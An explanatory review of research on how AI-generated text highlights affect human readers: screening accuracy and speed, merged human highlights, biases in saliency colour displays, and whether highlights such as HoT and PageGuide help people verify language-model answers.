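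The crowdsourcing platform's quality control may also have played a part. Workers had to pass a page of test questions before continuing. In the 0% group, this test could have removed the people who followed the highlights and kept those who ignored them.

Most highlighting software is right some of the time, so a mix of correct and incorrect highlights is more realistic than highlights that are always wrong. Users would soon abandon software that always marked the wrong passage.

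### How often was the software right?

In a third experiment, Ramírez and colleagues used machine-made highlights from BERTSum, a similar summariser called Refresh, and the question-answering version of BERT. They collected 8,129 judgements from 1,035 workers. The table gives the share of highlights that the researchers judged useful.

| Question | BERTSum | Refresh | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
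| Older adults | 38% | 24% | 49% |
| Social technology | 43% | 18% | 40% |
| Book reviews | 56% | 62% | 59% |

These shares, from 18% to 62%, all fall below the 66% to 100% range where the first experiment found clear time savings. None of the highlight groups was significantly more accurate than the plain-text group. All of them were faster than the plain-text group on the social technology question, but none were on the older-adults question. On the book reviews, only a group that saw nothing but useful machine highlights was faster.

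The question-answering model tended to mark "evidence" where there was none. This was a serious weakness for screening, because the right answer was "no" for 56% of the social technology abstracts and 41.5% of the older-adults abstracts.

Even the useful machine highlights, which were carefully selected, didn't reliably improve the final decision. They scored an F1 of 0.863 on older adults, slightly above plain text at 0.858, but scored lower than plain text on social technology (0.712 against 0.733) and books (0.924 against 0.938).

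The algorithms are now old, and current language models should find relevant passages much more often. The results about people are more likely to last, because even a better highlighter makes some mistakes, and its users have to decide how far to trust it. But the experiments cover only a narrow range of work. *Crowdsourced dataset to study the generation and impact of text highlighting* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) lists among the dataset's limitations that it has only two types of classification task, and that the harder versions used only one question.

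### Merging several highlighters

If several people mark the same document, their agreement gives some indication of which passages matter. Ramírez and colleagues scored each word as follows:

score = number of highlights that cover the word / number of people who highlighted the document

The software coloured every word with a score of at least 0.33, used a stronger colour for a higher score, and put words with unusual scores in bold. Suppose five people mark an abstract. Four mark "participants aged 65 to 80", two mark "retirement homes" and one marks "video calls". The scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so the first phrase gets a strong colour, the second a pale one and the third none.

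The effect of this rule depends on the number of people. With three, a single mark gives a score of 1/3 and passes, so the rule removes nothing and only the shading shows that the others disagreed. With seven, a word needs three marks. If each of the seven independently marks the deciding passage 70% of the time and a misleading passage 20% of the time, the merged display highlights the deciding passage 97% of the time and the misleading one 15% of the time. Requiring four marks would lower these figures to 87% and 3%. A developer can therefore raise the threshold to reduce false highlights, but the display will miss the deciding passage more often.

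This calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If a misleading phrase attracts nearly everyone, merging will give it a strong colour.

In the first experiment, merged human highlights raised F1 above plain text on all three questions, from 0.830 to 0.845 for older adults, 0.717 to 0.727 for social technology and 0.937 to 0.945 for books. Individual workers were not significantly more accurate, but the gain appeared when the researchers combined several workers' answers to each document. They suggest that merged highlights made workers' errors more independent, so a vote could correct them. But if everyone sees the same bad highlight, they may all make the same mistake.

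Merging the three algorithms' highlights helped less, since agreement between them adds little when most of the highlights are poor. The merged highlights beat the best single algorithm on every question, but by only 0.001 on social technology, and they beat plain text only on older adults (0.860 against 0.858).

### Do readers skip unmarked text?

Bad highlighting can impair understanding as well as classification. Ramírez and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Gier, Kreiner and Natz-Gonzalez in which students read text that had already been highlighted inappropriately. The highlighting harmed their comprehension and made them worse at judging how well they had understood. The second effect is a particular concern because readers who don't realise they have missed something have no reason to reread the text.

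Active reading seems to protect people from wrong highlights. In *Using an Electronic Highlighter to Eliminate the Negative Effects* (Gier, Kreiner and colleagues, 2011), participants marked passages themselves while they read, and this removed the harm from the existing highlights. A review tool could ask people to mark the passage that supports their decision, although this would take some of the time that highlighting is meant to save.

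Irrelevant highlights don't affect all readers equally. In *Do highlights affect comprehension?*, Dodson, Freund and Kopak (2017) divided readers by whether they usually rely on external cues or their own internal ones to organise information. With irrelevant highlights, comprehension fell significantly only among readers who rely on internal cues, although the researchers had expected the harm to fall on those who rely on external cues.

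Eye tracking shows more directly what people read, and the results depend a lot on how carefully they are reading. In *The effect of highlighting on processing and memory*, Yeari, Oudega and van den Broek highlighted either the central information in a text, the peripheral information, or nothing. People reread more of the peripheral information when it was highlighted, and less of it when the central information was highlighted. In all three cases they spent as long on the central information and remembered it equally well, so the wrong highlights wasted some of their time but didn't make them miss the main points.

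Some readers find important sentences without any marking. In *How task instructions and topic signaling affect text processing*, one of four types of reader spent a lot of time on topic sentences whether or not they were underlined.

People who skim behave differently. *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks* describes an experiment with web links, which stand out from the text much as highlights do. Skimming readers were less likely to skip linked words than unlinked ones. They also looked longer at rare linked words than at common linked ones, as people normally do when they process a word's meaning. They showed no such difference for unlinked words, so they were apparently taking in the unlinked text less fully.

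Direct evidence on highlights is mixed. *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (Huth, Koch et al., 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which about half of readers' fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) fell on highlighted areas. In the paper's own study, 12 people read short texts about animals with roughly half the facts marked, then answered a question from memory. Accuracy with highlights was about 40%, which was not significantly different from plain text, and people felt more rushed. *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki et al., 2023), a randomised study of legal work, found that highlighting had no effect on how participants divided their time.

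The crowdworkers probably relied on the highlights. On the social technology question, those shown highlights decided faster on long abstracts than on short ones, which would be strange if they were reading the full text.

Highlighting therefore doesn't always make people skip the rest of a text. Careful readers tend to find the main points even when those points aren't highlighted. A missing highlight is most dangerous when the deciding passage is a minor detail, like the river sentence in the volcano article, and the reader is skimming, as people who use highlights to save time are likely to do.

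### False marks and missing marks

A reader can at least see a false mark, notice that the passage doesn't answer the question and move on. This still takes time, and one participant in the contract study by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues complained that reading irrelevant highlights "wasted a lot of time". False marks can even be useful when they come with a model's answer, since some participants took irrelevant highlights as a sign that the answer was wrong. A passage that seems to settle the question but doesn't is more dangerous, and many of the bad highlights in the crowdworkers' tasks were of this kind.

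A missing highlight gives the reader nothing to check. Users of *Scim* (2022), a tool that highlights scientific papers for skimming, noticed some omissions when it highlighted only one contribution in a bulleted list, because they could see the others beside it. An ordinary paragraph has no list structure to show that a highlight is missing.

The neutral highlights in the first experiment give a rough idea of how much harm a missing highlight does, because they marked uninformative text and left the useful text plain. They scored 0.681 to 0.700, not far below plain text at 0.717, while the bad highlights scored 0.551 or less. On an abstract, then, misleading people did much more harm than failing to help them. Missing highlights could matter more in a 50-page contract, where few people would read all the unmarked text.

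The harm from a missing mark also depends on what the reader infers from it. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) compares two idealised readers who see only the details that software selects. A naive reader assumes that the hidden details have their usual values, given what is visible. A sophisticated reader knows how the software selects details and also learns from what it left out.

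Suppose software marks abnormal blood results in medical files. Of 1,000 files, 100 contain an abnormal result, and the software marks 80 of these and nothing else. For an unmarked file, a naive reader still puts the chance of an abnormal result at 10%. A sophisticated reader, who knows that the software misses a fifth of them, puts it at 20/920, or about 2%. A reader who believes the software never misses any puts it at zero and will overlook all 20. So readers can reasonably learn something from the absence of a mark, but only if they know how often the software misses an abnormal result.

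Guo and Spiess prove that a way of choosing details that is ideal for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones, so they recommend designing for the naive reader. They also show that revealing more isn't always better. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, a naive reader made better estimates from ten details chosen separately for each home than from all 43. Because the reader was simulated, and a person with a highlighted document can still read the rest, this result is only a reason to test shorter displays.

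A developer who can estimate the two costs can work out when to mark a passage. Let p be the probability that the passage is relevant, M the cost of leaving a relevant passage unmarked, and F the cost of marking an irrelevant one. Marking is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a false mark wastes 5 seconds of a reviewer's time and a missing one adds 45 seconds of searching, the software should mark anything with at least a 10% chance of being relevant. If readers tend to accept marked passages without checking them, a false mark could do as much harm as a missing one, and the threshold would rise to 50%. The right threshold therefore depends on how people use the marks, which a developer can only learn by watching people use them.

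Software can also make a missing highlight visible by reporting that it found no evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for courts that rule on debts when the defendant hasn't responded. For each legal requirement, a language model picks out quotes and tables from the case file, and the software discards any that it can't find in the original. If the remaining evidence is inadequate, the system flags the requirement for a person to check. So if the system misses the right page, the result should be an unnecessary check rather than an unnoticed omission.

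In a trial with 66 law students, those who used the system were 25.9% faster than those without it and, unlike the crowdworkers, also more accurate (by 6.0% on the average requirement). They caught most of the system's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students had judged correctly. Because they saw the system's recommendation and a written explanation as well as the highlighted quotes, the gains can't be attributed to the quotes alone.

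## How does the look of a highlight change what readers take from it?

Highlights can mislead readers even when the software has chosen them correctly. In an attribution display, readers have to judge how much a word counted by the depth of its colour, but other things on the page, such as the word's length and the colours next to it, can affect that judgement.

### Colours set at random

Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words on red backgrounds of varying depth. The colours supposedly showed how much each word had influenced a model that classifies sentiment. For each sentence, each worker rated how important one randomly chosen word had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, which produced 7,500 ratings.

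The software picked these colours at random, separately for each participant, instead of taking them from a model. With real attributions, a word's colour is tied to its other properties. "Wonderful" is long and strongly positive, and a sentiment model will probably give it a high value. If readers rate it as very important, they could be responding to its colour, its length or their own opinion of the word. With random colours, "wonderful" is dark for some readers and pale for others, so any tendency to rate long words higher must come from the readers themselves.

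Schuff and colleagues tested whether anything besides colour helped to predict the ratings, rather than marking them right or wrong, because a given shade of red has no correct rating. They used a statistical model that adds up a separate curve for each factor and allows for people who habitually give high or low ratings.

Colour had by far the largest effect, with an F statistic of 729 (a higher F means stronger evidence that a factor matters). Five other factors had significant effects, with F between 1.6 and 4.4:

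- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Ratings rose over the session, perhaps because people held back their highest ratings at first.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what matters.
- A word got a lower rating if other words in its sentence were darker.

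The comments support some of these interpretations. One person rated a full stop 3 because they could not see why it would matter, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Some people also seemed to treat the palest shades as no colour. One gave a surname the lowest rating and commented that the model "probably didn't even notice" it.

People mostly followed the colours, so a dark word would usually still seem more important than a pale one. The distortions are more likely to matter when two words have similar shades, because a reader may then pick the longer or more emotive word as the reason for the model's output.

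### Which effects appeared again?

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings of words in German sentences. This time the colours supposedly came from a fact-checking model. In a third study, 60 people gave 9,000 ratings of English review sentences with real values from integrated gradients. A third of these ratings were for ordinary coloured text, and the rest were for two alternative displays.

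*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports two more experiments with 150 sentences from Wikipedia. In one, 64 people saw random colours, and in the other, 36 people saw SHAP values from a fact-checking model. The table shows which factors significantly affected ratings of ordinary coloured text.

| Factor | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
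|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position in session | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Colour's rank in the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Position in sentence | No | Yes | No | No | No |
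| Sentiment | Yes | – | No | – | – |

Only word length had an effect in all five experiments. The factors that had an effect in only one could be chance findings, since each experiment tested seven or more factors. Jacovi and colleagues write that capital letters also had an effect with SHAP values, but this is doubtful because the p-value in their results table is 0.71.

The SHAP experiment is the closest to a real display. The F statistic for colour was 19 there, compared with 581 for random colours on Wikipedia sentences. Word length had an F of 4.4 in the SHAP experiment, and position in the session had 6.5. The drop for colour is probably due partly to the smaller number of participants and partly to SHAP giving most words small values, which leaves most of the text pale, so people have less colour to judge by. Word length could therefore matter more in practice than the first experiment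 suggests, although an F statistic measures the strength of the evidence, not how many points a rating moved.

### How neighbouring colours interfere

Jacovi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the colour of one word changes how people read the next. In "headquartered in New York since", for example, "York" belongs to the same phrase as "New" but not "since". The researchers identified phrases using grammar and statistics about which words commonly occur together.

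With random colours, they found two opposite effects. When a word's left neighbour belonged to the same phrase, some of the neighbour's importance carried over, so a dark "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. Psychologists call this assimilation. A dark but unrelated neighbour made the word seem less important, which is called contrast. *Truth or Square* (2020), a paper on how people read charts, describes a similar problem in vision generally, where nearby colours can make a colour look lighter or darker.

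| Neighbour | Random colours | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | F = 0.51, p = 0.038 | p = 0.49 |
| Left, unrelated | F = 1.50, p = 0.002 | p = 0.37 |
| Right, same phrase | p = 0.578 | F = 1.09, p = 0.01 |
| Right, unrelated | F = 0.47, p = 0.049 | F = 0.20, p = 0.06 |

Both experiments found that neighbours can matter, but they differed on which kinds do. Only one kind of neighbour had a significant effect in the SHAP experiment, and it was the one kind that had no significant effect in the random experiment. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that this is because the SHAP values of adjacent words are related. Two of the results for random colours are also only just significant, and would not remain so after a correction for running four tests. It would be premature to design a display around the specific pattern of assimilation and contrast.

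### Bars and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two ways to reduce these biases. The first replaced the coloured backgrounds with a bar for each word. Each bar has the same amount of space, however long the word is, and the top and bottom of that space mark fixed values of 1 and 0. People also tend to read position more precisely than colour intensity, according to *Truth or Square*.

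The second method kept the colours but adjusted them. The software used the statistical model from the first study to predict how important a word would seem, then compared this with the prediction for the same colour on a reference word. It lightened words that people would overrate and darkened words they would underrate. Changing one word's colour also changes the ranks of the others, so the software repeated the adjustment many times. In "I remain unhappy", this removed 84% of the bias the statistical model predicted.

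The third study tested both methods on 60 people, who each rated 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars.

| Bias | Bars | Corrected colours |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | Removed | Replaced by a different bias, about as distorting |
| Position in session | Still present | Removed |
| Most others, including the colour's rank | Still present | Still present |

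The result for bars and word length is convincing because word length clearly affected ratings of ordinary colours in the same study. The result for corrected colours is weaker. Position in the session had no significant effect on ratings of ordinary colours, so there may have been little bias for the correction to remove.

Corrected colours can also give two words with the same SHAP value different shades, which would confuse an auditor who compares the colours with the underlying numbers. Bars avoid this, but they take up extra space and separate the values from the words, so they suit a sentence better than an 800-word article. Some developers accept the bias. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) acknowledges that its tool, which shades important words in yellow, does not correct for word length.

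A bar can also summarise a whole text. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026) compared six displays for news statements in an experiment with 214 people. One display marked the biased words in grey. Another showed the proportion of biased words as a plain bar, and a third showed it on a gauge with sections labelled low, medium and high. People first read statements with one display or none, then marked the biased words in new statements without help.

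The grey highlights improved people's marking, and the gauge partly improved it. The plain bar did not, which suggests that an amount is hard to use without labels or examples. Unusually, this test measured what people learned rather than what they liked. However, experts had chosen the highlighted words, and each group had only about 30 people. Whether a statement agreed with the reader's politics also predicted missed bias more strongly than any of the displays did.

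### Words, phrases or sentences?

Jacovi and colleagues conclude from their results that word-by-word colouring is questionable, but they did not test an alternative. Boyle and colleagues found that experts preferred attributions for phrases a person had chosen, although the experts did not have to use them to make decisions.

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared highlighting by phrase with highlighting by term in two experiments with 104 IBM employees each. Colours from red (disagreement) to green (agreement) showed how well each part of an AI-written answer agreed with a source text. One wrong word lowered the score of the whole phrase in the phrase version, but of only that word or name in the term version.

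The first experiment used an answer about Beyoncé's films. People rated their trust in the system at an average of 3.54 out of 7 when terms were highlighted and 3.25 when phrases were. In the second experiment, which used answers to a medical or human resources question, trust was higher with phrases (3.53) than with terms (3.15). People in the second experiment also said that phrases made the answer easier to check (4.71 against 4.08), while the first found no significant difference on this measure.

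Do and colleagues think the number of marks may explain the conflict. The term version marked 10 terms in the first experiment, but 17 in the medical answer and 39 in the other. If the number of marks is the reason, the best unit depends on the length of the text, and they advise developers to adjust the unit to suit. In the first experiment, 53% of participants said they preferred phrases and 27% preferred terms.

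Participants' ratings favour highlighting phrases in longer answers, but participants never had to find the errors themselves. A higher trust rating is also not necessarily an improvement, since about half of the first answer was wrong.

There is even less evidence about whole sentences. The successful highlights in the matching experiment marked sentences, but that was only one of several differences from SHAP. None of these studies counted correct decisions while keeping the passages the same and varying only the unit of highlighting.

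### One colour, two colours or several?

The clearest test of colour comes from *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which returned to the task of spotting fake hotel reviews. After a short tutorial, 480 people each judged 20 reviews, with 80 people in each of six conditions. In one condition, the software marked the ten most important words in shades of blue. In another, it marked ten words in green or red, with green for words that suggested a genuine review and red for words that suggested a fake.

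People who saw green and red highlights were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 60% for people without help. Accuracy with blue highlights was not significantly different from accuracy without help (p = 0.67), and was significantly lower than with green and red (p < 0.001). For this task at least, marking a word as important helped little unless people could also see which answer it supported.

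The green and red highlights may have helped mostly by revealing the model's answer. The values came from a linear model, which adds up one weight per word, so a reader could often work out the prediction by checking whether green or red dominated. The model was right about 86% of the time. By the formula for blind switching given earlier, people would have to switch to the model's answer in 0.10 / (0.86 − 0.60), or about 38%, of disagreements to gain 10 points. Adding the predicted label to the green and red highlights made no significant difference, as one would expect if people had already inferred it.

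Two colours are therefore a sensible choice for showing evidence on both sides, but this experiment gives no evidence that they help people catch a model's mistakes. Red and green are also a poor pair for colour-blind readers. Do and colleagues, who used them too, suggest other colours or added shading for wider use.

A third option is to give each part of the reader's question its own colour, as in the Co-occurrence and Semantic highlights. Those highlights helped, but the experiment had no single-colour version to compare them with. Tools for skimming use a similar idea. *Open Response Explorer* (2026) describes Scim as colouring passages in a scientific paper by type, such as objective or method.

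The other evidence on several colours is users' comments. *CorpusStudio* (2025) describes a writing tool that retrieves sentences from earlier papers and gives each recurring word its own colour. Users said this helped them scan the sentences, although some found it overwhelming at first. They were more divided about the tool's option to turn repeated words grey. One user objected that these were the words they were trying to match, and another said their eyes still went to the grey words.

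Software can colour the letters instead of the background. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) compared six ways to highlight captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing students. Participants read with each style for about 20 minutes. They found coloured letters easiest to follow and liked them best. Captions are short and disappear quickly, so this result may not apply to documents.

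### Shades or a cut-off?

A display can shade every word by its value or mark only words beyond a threshold. Do and colleagues compared these two designs and a third that printed each score as a number. The threshold version marked only the parts of the answer that scored below 0.5, which were the likely errors.

In the second experiment, participants ranked all six designs and the plain text from 1 (best) to 7. Shading every phrase ranked best, averaging 2.56, significantly ahead of all the others. Marking only the low-scoring phrases averaged 3.62. Numbers on individual terms ranked about as poorly as plain text (5.16 and 5.14), and one participant complained that the "numbers in colored bubbles" made the text hard to read.

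In the same experiment, people liked having every term shaded but rated it significantly lower than plain text for ease of checking (4.23 against 4.81). No design got a significantly higher rating than plain text on this measure.

The comments that Schuff and colleagues collected suggest a problem with shading that these ratings would not reveal. If readers treat very pale words as unmarked, they are applying their own threshold, which may differ from one reader to the next. A threshold set by the developer is the same for everyone, and the display can state it. But it also removes differences in shade that some readers need. The legal editors at Thomson Reuters, for example, found the paler passages useful. None of these studies measured whether shading or a cut-off led to more accurate decisions.

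### How much should software mark?

The SHAP group in the matching experiment complained of too many highlights. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, tested how many words a reader needs by showing people only the highest-scoring words of a text and replacing the rest with dots. People had to work out whether a film review was positive or negative, or which of four topics a news item covered. Five workers judged each version, and the most common answer counted as the group's verdict.

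The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for words chosen by integrated gradients, which did best of the seven methods tested, and for random words.

| Words shown | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, integrated gradients | 74 | 81 | 87 | 80 | 87 |
| Film reviews, random words | 25 | 42 | 41 | 55 | 54 |
| News, integrated gradients | 79 | 81 | 87 | 79 | 80 |
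| News, random words | 46 | 57 | 70 | 77 | 73 |

With integrated gradients, five words were enough for most texts, and using more than ten or twenty helped little or not at all. The small differences could be due to chance, because each figure is based on 100 texts. The choice of words mattered most when there were few of them. With 30 words from a news item, random words did nearly as well as the highest-scoring ones.

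Extra words could turn a correct verdict into a wrong one, which Lu and colleagues call a flip. For one negative review, the workers were right with 5 or 10 words but wrong with 20 or more, possibly because the later words included "well". With integrated gradients, 28 of the 100 film reviews and 15 of the 100 news items flipped at some point. Some of these flips must be ordinary disagreement between workers, but in others the weaker evidence probably outweighed the strongest.

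The pattern was clearer for texts the model had misclassified. When integrated gradients was used to rank the words in news items, people identified the true topic of 50 out of 100 items from the top five words, but only 26 from the top 40.

These people could not read the rest of the text, as users of highlights normally can. The experiment therefore shows how much information a few words carry, not how much highlighting helps someone reading a full document. It also used broad categories and texts of at most 256 tokens. A reader looking for one detail, such as the rising rivers, could find that none of the ten high-scoring words mention it.

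In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) showed 136 people full passages with questions and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One display highlighted only the answer in the passage, while others coloured words throughout it according to an attribution method, such as integrated gradients. When the AI was right, people rated the answer-only display above integrated gradients. But accuracy did not differ significantly between displays, and it was highest in the integrated gradients group, even though people rated that display lowest. People evidently prefer a sparse display, but this experiment doesn't show that it leads to better answers.

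Another way to limit the amount of highlighting is to let readers do it themselves, with a cap on how much they can mark. *Open Response Explorer* cites a study in which this constrained highlighting improved reading comprehension compared with no highlighting.

### All at once or on demand?

Software can also leave the text plain until the reader asks for highlights. The argument for this comes mainly from complaints about clutter. In an earlier report on the Beyoncé experiment, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) also tested highlighting the parts of the source text that the AI had used for its answer. Trust rose from 2.63 to 3.23 out of 7, but the rating for ease of checking fell from 4.29 to 3.81. Some participants said the markings were overwhelming and distracting.

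Do and colleagues therefore recommend letting users filter highlights or turn them off. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it. The order of the displays could also have lowered the ratings, because participants saw the source highlights only after six displays that had already shown them the errors.

Some tools already give readers this control. The tool in *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* lets users turn highlighting off for close reading. They can also double-click a highlighted word to change its colour everywhere it appears, which makes matches in other documents easier to find. R2P2 shows matches for one chosen sentence at a time.

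*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* proposes letting readers ask for the importance of any word, or add and remove words to see how the prediction changes. Asking for a word's importance would be especially helpful in pale passages, where a reader could find out whether a word had a small value or none. The paper's experiments used fixed highlights, so they didn't test this suggestion either.

None of these works compared permanent highlights with highlights shown on demand. A comparison would need to record how often people ask for highlights as well as how accurate their decisions are, because people in a hurry might rarely ask and are also the most likely to skim past the deciding passage.

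## Do highlights help people check a language model's answer?

In the current form of task-specific highlighting, a language model answers a question about a document and highlights the facts that should support its answer. The highlights should lead readers to the text they need to check the answer. In the matching experiment, the task-specific highlighters worked separately from the model that scored the articles. Here the same model writes the answer and chooses the highlights, so if it misreads the document, its highlights will probably reflect the same misreading.

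### Linking an answer to the question

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduced Highlighted Chain of Thought, a prompting method. The model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the key facts, then writes out its reasoning with the same numbered tags around the phrases that use those facts. Software turns the tags into colours, so a reader can, for example, match a price in the answer with the price in the question.

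The model learns this format from eight examples in the prompt. The researchers first tagged 15 examples by hand. They counted a phrase as a key fact if nobody could answer the question without it, and they tagged phrases in the answer that referred to those facts. GPT-4o then used these 15 examples to tag the eight prompt examples for each set of questions. The rule for key facts is sensible, but there is no check that the model follows it on a new question.

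HoT prompting made the models of the time 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on most kinds of task. Some of this benefit didn't depend on marking the right words. When the researchers moved the tags in the example answers to random phrases, accuracy fell by 2.1 points but stayed 1.2 points above ordinary step-by-step prompting.

### Faster checking, but more missed errors

Nguyen and colleagues tested the highlights on 63 students, using 120 answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong. One group saw the answers with highlights and the other saw the same answers without highlights. Each student judged whether ten answers were correct, with no scratch paper and at most two minutes per answer.

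| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 s | 62.38 s |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 54.83% | 72.21% |

The highlights cut the time by 24%, but students who saw them accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for the other group. They also accepted more of the correct answers, though only by about 6 points. Overall, they were worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

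The effect on total accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If p is the share of answers that are correct, then

accuracy with highlights = 84.48p + 54.83(1 − p)

accuracy without highlights = 78.82p + 72.21(1 − p)

Highlights come out ahead when 5.66p > 17.38(1 − p), which means

p > 17.38 / (17.38 + 5.66) ≈ 0.75

Highlights would lower accuracy from 75.5% to 69.7% with a model that is right half the time, but would raise it from 78.2% to 81.5% with one that is right 90% of the time.

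Nguyen and colleagues use the same kind of formula to estimate an average gain of 3.3 points across 17 sets of questions. Their estimate also includes HoT's effect on the model, because it combines the highlighted condition with the higher accuracy that HoT prompting produced. On SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations that were hard for the models, the formula gives a loss for all five.

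A third option is to accept every answer without reading it. This gives an accuracy of p, which is higher than the accuracy of checking with highlights when the model is right more than about 78% of the time. On these figures, highlights are the most accurate of the three options only when the model is right between 75% and 78% of the time. That isn't a good reason to stop checking, because average accuracy gives very little weight to a good model's rare errors.

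### When a missed error is expensive

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs k times as much as rejecting a correct one. Highlights then reduce the total cost only when

p > 17.38k / (17.38k + 5.66)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 and the threshold is 75%, as before. If a missed error is ten times as bad as the other mistake, the model has to be right about 97% of the time, and if it is a hundred times as bad, 99.7% of the time.

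If a reviewer checked 100 answers from a model that is right on 90 of them, highlights would save about 25 minutes. The reviewer would wrongly reject 14 correct answers instead of 19, but would accept between four and five wrong answers instead of about three. This may be a good trade when checking trivia but would be a bad one when checking drug doses.

### How firm are these figures?

The students' scores varied widely, with reported spreads of 20 to 30 points that appear to be standard deviations between people. Each student judged only about five correct and five wrong answers, so a single judgement could move a score by 20 points. If the two groups were about equal in size, the loss on wrong answers was 17 points, give or take 13, and the gain on correct answers was 6 points, give or take 12. The loss is probably real, but the gain could be zero. If it is zero, highlights would not raise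 overall accuracy, however often the model was right.

The scoring may also have exaggerated both differences. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the student's verdict as "incorrect". The group without highlights was slower, so it probably ran out of time more often. Each time-out would have counted as a success when the model's answer was wrong and a failure when it was correct, which would produce the pattern in the results. The published averages don't show how much of the pattern this explains.

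The 75% break-even is therefore a rough guide for one kind of task and one display. Developers could calculate their own by measuring the same four percentages with their users.

### Real facts, wrong answers

Some of the wrong answers that students accepted show how highlights can mislead. In one example, the question was how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentions kicks of 46 and 19 yards, and then a 37-yard kick that ended the game. The model highlighted only the first two kicks and answered "two". Both are real and relevant, but the correct answer depends on the third. A student who checked only the highlighted text would find that it matched the model's answer.

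In an arithmetic problem, a man has saved 90 towards a festival that costs 420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model highlighted the right facts and correctly worked out the club's share as 84, but did not subtract it, so it answered 330 instead of 246. In another problem, the model multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097.

Highlights make it easier to check that the model copied a fact correctly, but they are much less useful for noticing a missing fact or a wrong calculation. A reader who has confirmed several highlighted facts may feel they have checked the whole answer.

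### Marking the source page

*PageGuide* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that marks evidence on the web page itself. Tin Nguyen, the first author of the HoT paper, also led the extension's development. The software numbers every visible element on the page and gives the model the list. The model must follow each factual claim in its answer with an element number and an exact phrase. When the user clicks the citation, the page scrolls to that element and highlights it. If the evidence is in a map or chart, another call to the model draws boxes and arrows on a screenshot. A second mode guides the user through a task across several pages and collects evidence at each step.

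In a study with 92 students, each person checked eight answers or completed tasks, half with the highlights and half without. The researchers balanced correct and wrong answers across the study.

| | Accuracy without highlights | Accuracy with highlights | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 65% | 77% | 73 s | 67 s |
| Model was right | 71% | 86% | 82 s | 71 s |
| Model was wrong | 60% | 70% | 76 s | 77 s |

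When the model was wrong, highlights did not save people time, but they did help them notice the error. Based on these figures, highlights would improve overall accuracy however often the model was wrong, because people were more accurate with them both when the model was right and when it was wrong.

The two experiments' results may differ because checking an answer without highlights was harder in the PageGuide study. In the HoT study, the whole question was on the screen and was usually short. In the PageGuide study, people had to search long, cluttered pages, and some complained that they could see only the model's output. On the single-page tasks, people were right 62% of the time with highlights and 53% without them, which is barely better than chance. The highlights showed them evidence that they would otherwise have struggled to find.

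The result is encouraging, but it comes from only 22 tasks, and all the participants were students. The times also call for some caution, because the overall averages are lower than the averages for both correct and wrong answers, which is impossible for simple averages of the same trials. A statistical model estimated the time saved at 5.6 seconds, so the overall difference is probably about right.

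### Letting the reader decide when to stop

*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) proposes ordering evidence sentences so that the reader can stop early. In its best method, a language model picks the most informative sentence, then picks each following one in light of those already chosen. This should prevent it from putting two versions of the same fact at the top.

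One example is the claim that the album "Telos" is by a band formed in New York City. A reader needs one sentence naming the band and another stating that it formed in Indianapolis. If the second of these comes third in the list, the reader has to read one sentence too many. Alt and colleagues score such a list as

1 / (sentences read − fewest sentences needed + 1) = 1 / (3 − 2 + 1) = 0.5

On a scale where a perfect order scores 1, GPT-4o scored 0.75 on average when it chose one sentence at a time and 0.69 when it ordered all the sentences at once. When the software ordered them by similarity to the claim, the score was 0.47. The one-at-a-time score fell to 0.51 for claims that needed three or more sentences, so readers would still often have to read past unhelpful sentences.

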